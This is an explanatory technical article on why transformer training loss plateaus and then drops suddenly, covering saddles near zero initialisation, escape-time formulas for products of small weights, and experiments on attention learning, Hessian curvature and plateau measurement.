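# Loss plateaus and sudden drops in transformer training: small initial weights and the escape from zero

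## Background: why weights near zero learn slowly

Training a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, means adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. The loss often stays almost level for a long stretch, called a plateau, well above its final value, and then falls steeply in a comparatively short time, called a drop. One explanation is that the weights usually start as small random numbers, so the model begins close to the point where every weight is zero. Training never moves if it starts exactly at that point, and if it starts nearby, it moves away slowly at first and then faster and faster.

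Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a single-layer transformer to read 16 random whole numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss hardly moved between roughly the 50th and 150th training steps, then fell quickly to its lowest value. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, had earlier found the same pattern when BERT, an early transformer language model, learned to fill in missing entries in tables of numbers. They changed no settings during the run, so the drop must come from training itself.

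### Loss, gradient descent and attention

The loss L is a function of all the weights θ together. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one), averaged over the training text. The gradient ∇L is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its own slope:

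new θ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the learning rate. When η is very small, the steps blend into a continuous motion, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and the name for this limit is gradient flow. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares it to a heavily damped marble sliding down a landscape whose height is the loss. Such a marble builds up no momentum. It moves fast on steep ground and hardly at all on level ground.

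Most of the theory of plateaus uses gradient flow, because its differential equations are easier to solve than a long series of separate steps. Practitioners mostly use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by a running estimate of its recent gradients, so a small gradient slows a weight much less than it does under gradient flow. Gopalani and Hu still saw the plateau with Adam, and saw similar behaviour with stochastic gradient descent, which applies the rule above to a random batch of examples at each step. The shape of the curve therefore does not depend on which of these optimisers is used, though a formula for the plateau's length may.

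A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to its input.

Attention uses four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn the vector h at each position into a query and a key, and the dot product of position i's query with position j's key is a score. For each i, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives positive numbers A_ij that add up to one over j, and the table of these numbers is called the attention map. The output at position i is W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V h_j, where W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the output matrix.

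Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as A_ij. Theorists favour it because its output is a plain product of weight matrices and inputs. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) describes how the softmax alone can make the gradients of W_Q and W_K vanish, for instance when nearly all the attention falls on one position. Gopalani and Hu chose linear attention to rule out this cause, and the plateau still appeared.

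### Two weights and a saddle

The smallest model with a plateau has two weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, arrived at it while studying networks that only multiply. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the product ab should equal some positive number s. Up to a constant, the loss is

E(a, b) = ½(s − ab)²,

and its two slopes are

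∂E/∂a = −b(s − ab) and ∂E/∂b = −a(s − ab).

Each slope is the remaining error (s − ab) times the other weight, up to sign. At a = b = 0 the error is s, but both slopes are zero because both weights are zero. With a single weight and the loss ½(s − a)², the slope at a = 0 is −s, so training is fast from the start.

A fixed point, which many papers call a critical point, is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so training that starts there stays there. Whether training that starts nearby stays nearby depends on how the loss changes around the point. At the origin, the loss is ½s². Moving to a = b = δ, for some small δ, lowers it to about ½s² − sδ², while moving to a = δ and b = −δ raises it to about ½s² + sδ². Moving only one of the weights leaves the loss unchanged. A fixed point from which the loss falls in at least one direction is a saddle, so the origin is a saddle.

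The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, gives the same information for any number of weights. Its eigenvectors are the directions that it only stretches or flips, and each eigenvalue is the scaling factor. At the origin, the Hessian of E has zeros on its diagonal and −s elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue −s, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue +s. The loss curves downwards along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is negative.

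Under gradient flow, a small deviation from the fixed point along an eigenvector of the Hessian changes at a rate equal to minus the eigenvalue times the deviation. The deviation therefore grows exponentially along (1, 1), at rate s, and shrinks along (1, −1). The table shows single steps of gradient descent from three starting points, with s = 1 and η = 0.1.

| a = b before the step | Loss before the step | Growth of each weight | Fall in loss |
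|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49990 | 10.0% | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.49005 | 9.9% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.28125 | 7.5% | 0.028 |

Relative to their size, the weights grow slightly faster at the start than they do later. But the loss falls over a thousand times more per step in the last row than in the first, because near zero the loss depends on the product of two small numbers. The early growth is therefore invisible on a plot of the loss, which shows a plateau. The escape time is the time from the start to a clear fall in the loss, and it depends on s and on the size of the initial weights.

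Saxe and colleagues also showed that a² − b² stays constant under gradient flow, so (a, b) moves along a hyperbola until it reaches the curve ab = s, where the error is zero. Training fails to reach this curve only if it starts on the line a = −b, in which case it converges to the origin.

A random start almost never lies exactly on that line, but it can lie close to it. Training code commonly draws each initial weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε, the initial scale. A number called the random seed determines the draws. One seed might give a = 0.01 and b = 0.01, and another might give a = 0.01 and b = −0.008. The weights are similar in size in both cases, but in the second the part along (1, 1) is ten times smaller, so it has to grow more before the loss falls.

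### Products of weights in larger networks

The two-weight loss also applies to some larger networks. Saxe and colleagues analysed linear networks, which only multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. With two matrices, the gradient of each has the other as a factor, just as with a and b. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial matrices are suitably aligned, the training equations split into separate copies of the two-weight problem. Each copy corresponds to one pattern in the data, which pairs a direction of the input with a direction of the output, and its s is the strength of the correlation between them. The alignment is a strong assumption, but simulations that started from small random weights without it followed the formulas closely. So did a network with a nonlinear activation function on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably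 depends on the problem.

In a chain of more than two weight matrices, the gradient for each matrix contains all the others as factors. With three weights, the loss is ½(s − abc)² and the slope for a is −bc(s − abc). If all three weights are 0.01, this slope is about a hundred times smaller than it would be with two. The Hessian is also zero at the origin, so it has no negative eigenvalue to indicate a direction of descent. The loss still falls when all three weights grow together, so the origin is a degenerate saddle. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that when three or more layers start with small weights, the delay before the loss drops grows much faster as the initial weights shrink than it does with two layers.

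*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) writes fully connected, convolutional and attention layers in one form. A layer is a sum over units, which are neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Each unit computes a function φ(z; u) of its input z and its inner weights u, and multiplies the result by an outer weight v. The gradient for v has φ(z; u) as a factor, and the gradient for u has v as a factor. When u and v are both zero, the gradient for u is therefore zero, and the gradient for v is also zero if φ(z; 0) = 0 for every input. This condition holds for linear units, ReLU and tanh neurons without a bias, and heads with linear attention. The weights of such a layer have zero gradient when they are all zero, whatever the data and whatever the other layers compute.

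Softmax attention does not meet this condition. When W_Q and W_K are zero, all scores are equal, so the softmax spreads the attention evenly and the head outputs the plain average of the values. The value matrix can already receive a gradient through that average, as long as the output matrix is not zero. But W_Q and W_K still slow each other's learning when both are small. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient equations for a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, in which the gradient for W_Q has W_K as a factor and the gradient for W_K has W_Q as a factor. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the matrix that turns vectors into predictions depend on each other in a similar way. This model therefore also has a zero fixed point, where all the weights are zero.

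Residual connections add each block's input to its output. A block with weights near zero therefore passes its input on almost unchanged and does not shrink the gradients of the blocks before and after it. The multiplication that slows training is mostly between small weight matrices within the same block.

This account may not explain the plateaus practitioners see. Gopalani and Hu object that the existing proofs for transformers need restrictive assumptions, such as diagonal attention matrices and a vanishingly small initial scale. In their experiment, the model learned part of the task, copying the first number, before the loss dropped, so its weights had already moved some distance from their starting point. That is compatible with the account if one group of weights had grown while another was still near zero. They trace the delay to slow learning of the attention map but leave open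 why it is slow. The argument also does not apply if the initial weights are too large. According to Zhang and colleagues, networks that start from large random weights generally do not show the stepwise pattern.

### Grokking and emergence with model size

Grokking also involves a sudden improvement after a long wait. The model memorises a fixed set of training examples, which brings its training loss down, but its accuracy on other examples stays poor for a long time before rising abruptly. Plotting the training loss distinguishes grokking from a plateau, because in grokking the loss falls long before the improvement, whereas on a plateau it is stuck. The experiment with sums modulo 17 cannot be a case of grokking, because Gopalani and Hu generated 256 new examples for every step, so the model had no fixed set to memorise.

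Emergence most often refers to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so it involves comparing separate training runs, whereas a plateau occurs within a single run. Gopalani and Hu note that researchers often count sudden drops during training as emergence too. Rawal and DeWeese point out that every run ends at some budget, and that the final model lacks whatever it has not learned by then. So if a run stops in the middle of a plateau, the final model lacks the ability, and its score cannot show whether the model was too small or the training too short.

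### Where the theory began

Researchers analysed plateaus before transformers existed. Biehl and Schwarze (1995), in *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, derived exact equations for very large networks that learn from one random example at a time, and reported effects of symmetries in the problem. In the same year, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, trained a "student" network with three hidden units to imitate a "teacher" network of the same size. The student's units soon behaved alike, and the error stayed at about 0.02 until tiny differences left over from the random start had grown enough for each unit to specialise. The length of the wait depended on those initial differences and on the learning rate. During the wait, the student was near an unstable fixed point where the units were equal to each other but not zero. Fukumizu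 and Amari (1999; journal version 2000), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, explained the origin of such points by showing that any fixed point of a network with one fewer hidden unit reappears in the larger network as lines of fixed points. In one of their simulations, training that began near such a line stayed on a plateau for about 50,000 passes through the data before the error fell. Zhang and colleagues later extended these embedded fixed points to attention layers. In their scheme, the zero fixed point corresponds to a network with no working units, and training can pass near one saddle after another as more units come into use, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

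## Recognising a plateau and measuring its length

Researchers usually measure a plateau's length as the number of training steps before the loss crosses a threshold, but their thresholds differ. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the one relevant token in a long sequence and apply a linear map to it. They counted the steps until the test loss fell to a fifth of its initial value, from 0.5 to 0.1. For one set of runs they raised the threshold to 0.4, because some of those runs learned much more slowly than others after the drop had begun. A low threshold would have counted the slow finish as part of the plateau.

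*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) defines the end of the plateau as the point where the loss falls below half its plateau value. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed loss of 1.3. Its models predicted the successive states of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes according to a lookup table. Each cell had four possible values, so uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. A threshold of 1.3 is so close to this that it marks the beginning of the drop, whereas a threshold of a fifth of the initial loss marks a point near the end of the drop.

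All these rules count from the first step of training, so they include any early fall in the loss before the plateau begins. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), a study of an alternative to the usual way of computing gradients, defines both the start and the end of a plateau. Its reference is the loss of a predictor that gives every input the same probabilities. On a plateau, the smoothed loss stays within 3% of this reference for at least 50 steps, while accuracy is no more than 5 percentage points above the share of the most common class. The plateau ends at the first later loss measurement below 90% of the reference.

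The model with two weights a and b shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a and b start equal, the target for their product is 1, and both follow gradient flow. The table gives the time the loss takes to reach three different fractions of its initial value.

| Initial value of a and b | Time to 90% of initial loss | Time to 50% | Time to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.0001 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 |

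The plateau is 1.5 times as long under the 20% rule as under the 90% rule with initial weights of 0.01, and 1.2 times as long with initial weights of 0.0001. The difference is about 1.6 units of time in both cases, because it depends on the shape of the drop and not on the time before it. Plateau lengths from studies with different thresholds are therefore comparable when the plateaus are long, but much less so when they are short. Comparisons also depend on the unit of time. Zucchet and colleagues measured their simplified model in gradient-flow time and their transformers in optimisation steps. Steps are proportional to gradient-flow time under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, but not under Adam.

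Some loss thresholds are impossible to reach. Gopalani and Hu computed the loss over the whole sequence, including the random input numbers, which no model can predict. Those numbers alone keep the average loss above about 1.3, while uniform guessing over the 18 possible tokens gives about 2.9, so the loss can never fall to a fifth of its initial value. Computing the loss on only the predictable tokens avoids this problem.

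Splitting the loss by output token also helps, because one curve can contain several plateaus. In a different task, Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each indicating whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. The total loss had long plateaus with sharp drops between them. The separate curves showed that the model learned one more output bit at each drop.

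### What the model outputs during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu recorded what happens inside a small model while its loss is flat. The model's task, the moving-window sum, is to add neighbouring numbers. Given inputs x₁ to x₁₆, each between 1 and 16, followed by a separator token, it has to output y₁ = x₁ and, for each later position, y_i = (x_{i−1} + x_i) mod 17. The model had a single linear attention head, and they trained it using Adam with a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and no weight decay. Because the head was linear, a saturated softmax cannot be the only cause of the plateau. Saturation may make the plateau worse, though, since the same task gave a longer one with softmax attention.

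During the plateau, the model solved only part of the task, copying y₁, and otherwise tended to repeat the same token. Gopalani and Hu measured this by the repetition frequency, the share of outputs that equal the next output. It rose to about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps, compared with about 0.06 in correct answers. Meanwhile, the hidden states (the vectors that represent each position inside the model) became nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, reached about 0.95 over all output positions except the first. Neither pattern existed at initialisation. The vectors became parallel in the attention layer, whose inputs stayed distinct while its outputs quickly grew in length and lined up.

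Other tasks had other partial solutions. When adding two numbers of up to four digits, the model first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When rearranging a sequence, it first learned to output the right tokens in the wrong order. In a running-total task, where neighbouring outputs are never equal, it still repeated a small set of tokens, but not back to back. When the correct answer was x₁ repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetitive output is thus easy for a transformer to learn, which probably explains why it comes first.

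### Intervening on the attention map

The correct attention map for the moving-window sum is obvious: y₁ should draw on x₁, and every later y_i should draw on x_{i−1} and x_i. Gopalani and Hu could therefore define an attention progress measure,

APM = Σ_{(i,j)∈Ω} |A_ij| / Σ_{(i,j)} |A_ij|,

where Ω is the set of correct pairs of positions. The absolute values are necessary because linear attention scores can be negative. The measure rose smoothly from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. Part of this rise took place during the plateau, while the repetition frequency and the cosine similarity were already falling.

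To test whether the attention map sets the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the map's entries at the correct positions by a constant c during training, except in the row for y₁. With c = 10 from the first step, the loss reached its lowest value sooner, and the cosine similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. When they instead began multiplying by 10 at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity fell at once. With c = 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau was much longer, and the model repeated tokens throughout.

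Multiplying by 10 gives the model part of the answer, so faster training is not surprising. A retraining experiment is more informative because it compares different parts of the model. Gopalani and Hu took the embeddings and the query and key matrices from a finished run, froze them, and retrained the rest from random weights. The plateau disappeared, and the cosine similarity rose only to about 0.45, or to about 0.15 when they also froze the value and output matrices. Freezing the finished feed-forward block or the finished embeddings instead left a long plateau. In this model, then, the plateau lasts until the attention map is learned.

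The plateau also appeared in models with two, four and six layers, with several heads, and with different vector sizes, although models with shorter vectors took longer. Gopalani and Hu also looked at early checkpoints of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo-2. They had the models generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 multiple-choice science questions. In four Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.4 to 0.65 at initialisation and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and about 0.43 at step 600. Language models evidently pass through a similar repetitive phase, but Gopalani and Hu did not alter the attention maps of these models, so this check cannot show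 that slow attention learning prolongs it.

### A plateau with a predictable height

Sahasrabudhe designed a task whose plateau height can be calculated beforehand. Each input contains a six-character string B and a two-character selector z. Every B has K possible four-character answers, and z determines which is correct. A model that ignores z can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the K answers, which gives a loss of log K (natural logarithm). Using z allows a model to reach a loss of zero.

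Sahasrabudhe's main model was a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights, trained using AdamW, a variant of Adam, with batches of 128 examples and a learning rate of 10⁻³. The loss fell to log K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to several thousand, and then dropped sharply to almost zero. For values of K from 3 to 36, the plateau's height was 1.01 ± 0.02 times log K. A threshold set at some fraction of the initial loss could have been misleading here, because the loss might cross it during the first fall, before the plateau begins.

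The length of the plateau depended on the number of different training examples D, which is K times the number of strings, but not separately on K. For K of 5, 10, 20 and 36, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps with D at 10,000 and about 3,950 steps with D at 20,000. Over ten dataset sizes from 3,000 to 36,000, its length grew as D^1.19, so doubling the data made it about 2.3 times as long. Measured in passes through the data, it grew from about 19 to about 31 over the same range. The fitted exponent depends slightly on the threshold used to mark the end of the plateau. It was 1.22 with a threshold of 30% of log K and 1.12 with 70%. In a separate comparison of architectures, the transformer's exponent was 1.70, so the finding that the plateau grows faster than the data is more secure than the figure of 1.19.

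The model learned to use the selector z across strings at about the same time. Halfway through the wait, its accuracy was below 80% on all 200 sampled strings. By one and a half times the wait, it had reached 80% on 99% of them for K = 10 and on 87% for K = 20. Sahasrabudhe also tested whether the model was using z by shuffling the selectors within a batch and recording how much the loss rose. The rise became measurable about half a waiting time before the drop.

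Recurrent networks and networks without any attention also plateaued at log K before their loss dropped, so attention is not necessary for this kind of plateau. A two-layer linear network stayed at log K for all 30,000 steps because it cannot combine B and z as the task requires. Not every partial solution produces its own plateau. In a version with two selectors, one choosing among five groups of answers and the other among the four answers in a group, the loss plateaued only at log 20, and not at the level that corresponds to using only one selector.

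### Curvature, noise and seeds

Sahasrabudhe estimated the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian at several points during training. On the plateau with K = 20, the largest was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. The negative eigenvalue means the plateau is near a saddle, not in a valley. The escape direction is very shallow, with curvature about 560 times smaller than in the steepest direction. After the drop, the smallest eigenvalue became slightly positive.

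The value −0.005 does not directly give the plateau's length. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁻³, a deviation with this growth rate would take about 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), but the whole plateau lasted about 4,000 steps. AdamW takes much larger steps along directions where the gradient is small, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

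During the plateau, the cosine similarity between successive changes in the weights was about 0.04, so the changes were in nearly unrelated directions. It also rose at the drop, to about 0.8. Sahasrabudhe interprets this as the weights drifting across a flat region until they happen to line up with the shallow direction of descent.

Sahasrabudhe found that gradient noise slowed the model's escape from the plateau, whereas noise should help a model escape a valley with walls around it. Raising the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, which makes the steps both larger and noisier, lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 5 × 10⁻³ the run did not converge. Under gradient flow, the plateau lasts a fixed time, equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so raising the rate to 2 × 10⁻³ should have shortened the wait nearly sevenfold.

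Changing the batch size gave weaker evidence. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, and the model needed 23 times as many steps with 32 examples per batch as with 512. Measured in total examples, though, batches of 32 took only 1.8 times as many as batches of 128 or 256, and batches of 512 also took slightly more than these. Sahasrabudhe suggests that the noise mostly pushes the weights along steep directions, which do not lead out of the saddle. Nobody measured the direction of the noise in these runs.

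Most runs used a single random seed. Where Sahasrabudhe repeated a run with three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22% and 71% of its mean. With 36,000 examples and the standard learning rate, the three seeds gave a mean of 10,867 steps and a standard deviation of 3,349, while the single run in the main series gave 8,750. The wait still grew with dataset size in every multi-seed comparison at the same learning rate. But the reported confidence interval for the exponent, 1.14 to 1.31, comes from one run per dataset size and is probably too narrow.

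### Features that appear before the drop

Parts of a model other than the attention map can improve unnoticed. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with well-known algorithms, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search. To see whether a model had learned an intermediate step, such as the carry bit in addition, they applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a quantity from the model's internal vectors. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples and compared it with the same probe on a model with random weights.

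For addition, multiplication, graph search and finding the largest sum in a sequence, the probes could read some of these intermediate quantities while the loss was still flat or falling slowly. Naidu and colleagues call them quiet features. They tested whether the models used these features by removing the probe's direction from the internal vectors and measuring the loss again. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than 10⁻⁹ to 0.03, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. In graph search, removing the list of nodes still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13.

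Removing a quiet feature did not always raise the loss. Removing the next bit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition, but raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition. Many quiet features also became harder to read again after the drop, which suggests that the models began to represent the same information differently or stopped using it. The removal experiments show that trained models depend on some of these features, but not that the features caused the drop. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because, in a task like addition, a model that gets only some of the steps right still gets the answer wrong.

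### Partial solutions and the zero fixed point

Like Gopalani and Hu's model, Sahasrabudhe's models had already moved away from the zero fixed point when their loss became flat. A model that has learned which K answers belong to each string must have changed many of its weights considerably, and its outputs are far from zero.

If only some of the weights, such as the query and key matrices, are still close to zero, the zero fixed point describes only those weights. Any calculation of their escape time must then use the gradients they receive from a model that has already learned something. One way to test this is to reduce the initial scale of only the suspected weights, which should lengthen the plateau if they cause it. Sahasrabudhe's negative eigenvalue shows that there is a saddle, but not which weights, if any, are near zero.

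The height of a plateau is often the quickest clue to what the model has learned. One can calculate the loss of simple strategies, such as constant prediction, copying a token or ignoring part of the input, and see which matches the plateau. For the plateau at log K, this comparison identifies the strategy almost exactly.

### A checklist for a training run

A flat loss curve looks the same whether the model is leaving a saddle, has reached its final loss, or is training at too low a learning rate. Four measurements help distinguish these cases.

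1. Progress in the attention map. If the correct map is obvious, compute the attention progress measure. If not, the entropy of each head's attention shows how widely the head spreads it. When the model of Baherwani and colleagues learned a new output bit, the entropy of two heads fell sharply at the drop. For a run that has already passed its drop, they also offer a direct test: insert the attention maps from a checkpoint after the drop into the one before it. In Pythia models, doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the gain in the probability of the correct token. If the correct map is available, adding a bonus to the right attention scores during training is another test. In their cellular automata, this shortened the plateau to about 100 steps however long the sequence was, which points to attention as the bottleneck.

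2. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Power iteration estimates it by multiplying a vector by the Hessian again and again, which does not require storing the whole matrix. Sahasrabudhe used 50 rounds on a batch of 512 examples, and the estimates changed little with larger batches or more rounds. A clearly negative value means that there is a way down. A value near zero is not proof that there is none, because, as Rawal and DeWeese point out, the saddle at zero in a deep network need not have any negative eigenvalue. The value also varies along the plateau, so one checkpoint is not enough. The ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue was about 560 at a typical checkpoint with K = 20, but it averaged 12,100 over the plateau.

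3. The rank of the weight change. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it acts on. Random initial matrices have full rank, so one has to subtract them first. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, did this for the product of the key and query matrices in vision transformers. The change had low rank, and the rank grew during training, more clearly on the large image collection ImageNet than on the smaller CIFAR-10. In their theory, which assumes diagonal weight matrices and a very small initial scale, the rank rises by at most one at the end of each plateau. Since real matrices have many tiny singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions), stable rank is a more practical measure: the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest.

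4. Agreement between successive steps. Save the weights at regular intervals and compute the cosine similarity between one change and the next. Adam averages roughly its last ten gradients, so neighbouring steps always agree to some extent, and the intervals should be much longer than that. A rise from near zero towards 0.8, as in Sahasrabudhe's runs, means that the weights have found a consistent direction. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, has a version that counts such directions. It takes the singular values of a window of recent weight changes and looks for the largest ratio between one value and the next. Directions above this gap are signal, and those below it are noise. Xu found two signal directions in a language model with 51 million weights and three in GPT-2, which has 124 million. With a window of ten changes, a random projection to just 100 numbers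 per change preserved the gap to within 5.7%, so the measurement is feasible for large models. The signal preceded a sudden improvement by 600 to 1,700 steps in cases of grokking, where the training loss is already low, so it may not give the same warning on a plateau.

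## Calculating the time to escape from zero

For the model with two weights, the length of the plateau can be calculated exactly. It grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the initial scale, so starting from very small weights lengthens the plateau only a little. With a third small weight in the product, the length grows in proportion to 1/ε instead, and a plateau of a few time units becomes one of hundreds.

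### Two weights

Under gradient flow, the two weights obey

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

If both start at ε, they stay equal. By the product rule, u = ab then obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it nears the limit of its food supply. Saxe and colleagues used it to time learning in linear networks. Dividing both sides by u(s − u) and integrating gives

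ln(u/(s − u)) = ln(u₀/(s − u₀)) + 2st,

where u₀ = ε² is the starting value of the product. The logarithm on the left rises in a straight line, while u itself follows an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

The product reaches half its final value when the logarithm is zero, which happens at time

t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

When s = 1 and ε = 0.01, u₀ is 0.0001 and the half-way time is about 4.6. With ε = 0.001, u₀ is 0.000001 and the half-way time is about 6.9. As u rises from 10% to 90% of its final value, the logarithm goes from −ln 9 to ln 9, which takes (ln 9)/s, or about 2.2 time units, in both cases. Starting with weights ten times smaller therefore lengthens the plateau by 2.3 time units but does not change the length of the drop.

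The loss depends on the square of s − u, so at the half-way time it is a quarter of its initial value. Under plain gradient descent with η = 0.01, the half-way time is about 460 steps for ε = 0.01 and about 690 steps for ε = 0.001.

*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this curve with that of a model with one weight per input, which obeys da/dt = s − a. With s = 1, this weight is halfway to its target after about 0.7 time units, however small it was at the start. It takes 2.2 time units to go from 10% to 90%, the same as in the two-factor model. The second factor therefore delays the drop without slowing it. For inputs of any variance, the paper gives the growth rate as the average product of input and target, E[xy], which one can compute from the data before training.

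Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, delays the escape from zero. A decay of strength λ lowers the growth rate of the two weights from s to s − λ, and if λ is larger than s, the weights shrink back to zero. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, tested a similar formula on a model in which a product of two weights learns the one useful feature while separate weights fit the training data through irrelevant features. With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, the model reached 95% test accuracy at about the predicted times. With a weak signal and a weight decay of 0.001, the formula gives a growth rate of zero, and the model never reached that accuracy.

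### The general formula

The same reasoning applies near any saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. As in the two-weight case, a small deviation from the saddle along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −μ grows exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(μt),

where δ₀ is the part of the initial deviation along that eigenvector. If the loss clearly falls once the deviation reaches some size R, the escape time is

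t = (1/μ) ln(R/δ₀).

For weights that start at scale ε, δ₀ is usually about ε. If R is about 1, the escape time is roughly (1/μ) ln(1/ε).

In the two-weight model μ equals s, so with s = 1 and ε = 0.01 the formula gives ln 100, which matches the exact half-way time to three decimal places. The match is this close partly by luck, because R depends on the loss threshold, and doubling R adds about 0.7/μ to the result for any ε.

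δ₀ depends on the random seed, so the half-way time does too. Starting at 0.01 and −0.008 increases it from 4.6 to 6.9. Larger networks have several growing directions, and the one with the largest growth rate usually determines the first escape.

One can estimate μ without computing the Hessian by training twice, once from a random draw of initial weights and once from the same draw divided by ten. The seed and the threshold affect both runs equally, so the difference between the two plateau lengths is (ln 10)/μ, or about 2.3/μ. This works with plain gradient descent if the plateau length is logarithmic in the scale of the initial weights.

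The formula becomes inaccurate in several situations:

- The weights are no longer small. At a = b = 0.5 and s = 1, they grow 25% more slowly than the linear approximation implies, and the growth stops altogether at a = b = 1. The formula therefore gives the time of the drop but not its shape.
- Training does not start near the saddle. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that the dividing line for wide linear networks is an initial variance of about 1/w, where w is the width of the hidden layers. At a width of 1,000, this is a standard deviation of about 0.03. With a larger variance, training starts close to a solution and far from any saddle. In their experiments on networks with four weight matrices, the plateaus then disappeared as the width grew from 10 to 1,000. With a smaller variance, they became longer as the width grew.
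- The optimiser is Adam. Without gradient noise, it moves each weight by roughly η per step, so two weights need around 1/η steps to reach 1, whether they start at 0.01 or at 0.001.
- The Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so μ is zero and the formula gives no finite time. This happens as soon as the product contains three small weights.

### Three weights

With three equal weights w and a target Γ for their product, the slope of the loss for each weight contains the other two. Gradient flow gives

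dw/dt = w²(Γ − w³).

While w is small, the w³ term hardly matters, which leaves dw/dt = Γw². Dividing by w² and integrating gives

1/w(t) = 1/ε − Γt, or w(t) = ε/(1 − Γεt).

In this approximation, w becomes infinite at t = 1/(Γε). The actual weight levels off as its cube approaches Γ, but it escapes at nearly the same time. For Γ = 1, the escape time is about 100 with ε = 0.01 and about 1,000 with ε = 0.001.

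The wait is long because the weight's growth rate, Γw, is proportional to the weight. With ε = 0.01, the weight takes 50 time units to double to 0.02, another 25 to reach 0.04 and another 12.5 to reach 0.08, so the first doubling takes up half of the wait. With two weights, every doubling takes the same 0.7 time units until the drop begins.

The table gives exact half-way times for products of one to four equal weights whose target is 1.

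| Weights in the product | Growth while w is small | Half-way time, ε = 0.01 | Half-way time, ε = 0.001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dw/dt = 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | dw/dt = w | 4.6 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | dw/dt = w² | 99 | 999 | 2.0 |
| 4 | dw/dt = w³ | 5,000 | 500,000 | 1.8 |

The drop takes about two time units in every row. With three weights and ε = 0.001, it is 0.2% as long as the wait, so the loss curve looks like a vertical step on a plot of the whole run.

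### Why a Hessian test can miss the saddle

With three weights, the Hessian is zero at the origin because the second derivative of abc with respect to any two weights is the third weight, which is zero there. Increasing all three weights by δ lowers the loss by about Γδ³, and this decrease comes entirely from the third derivatives.

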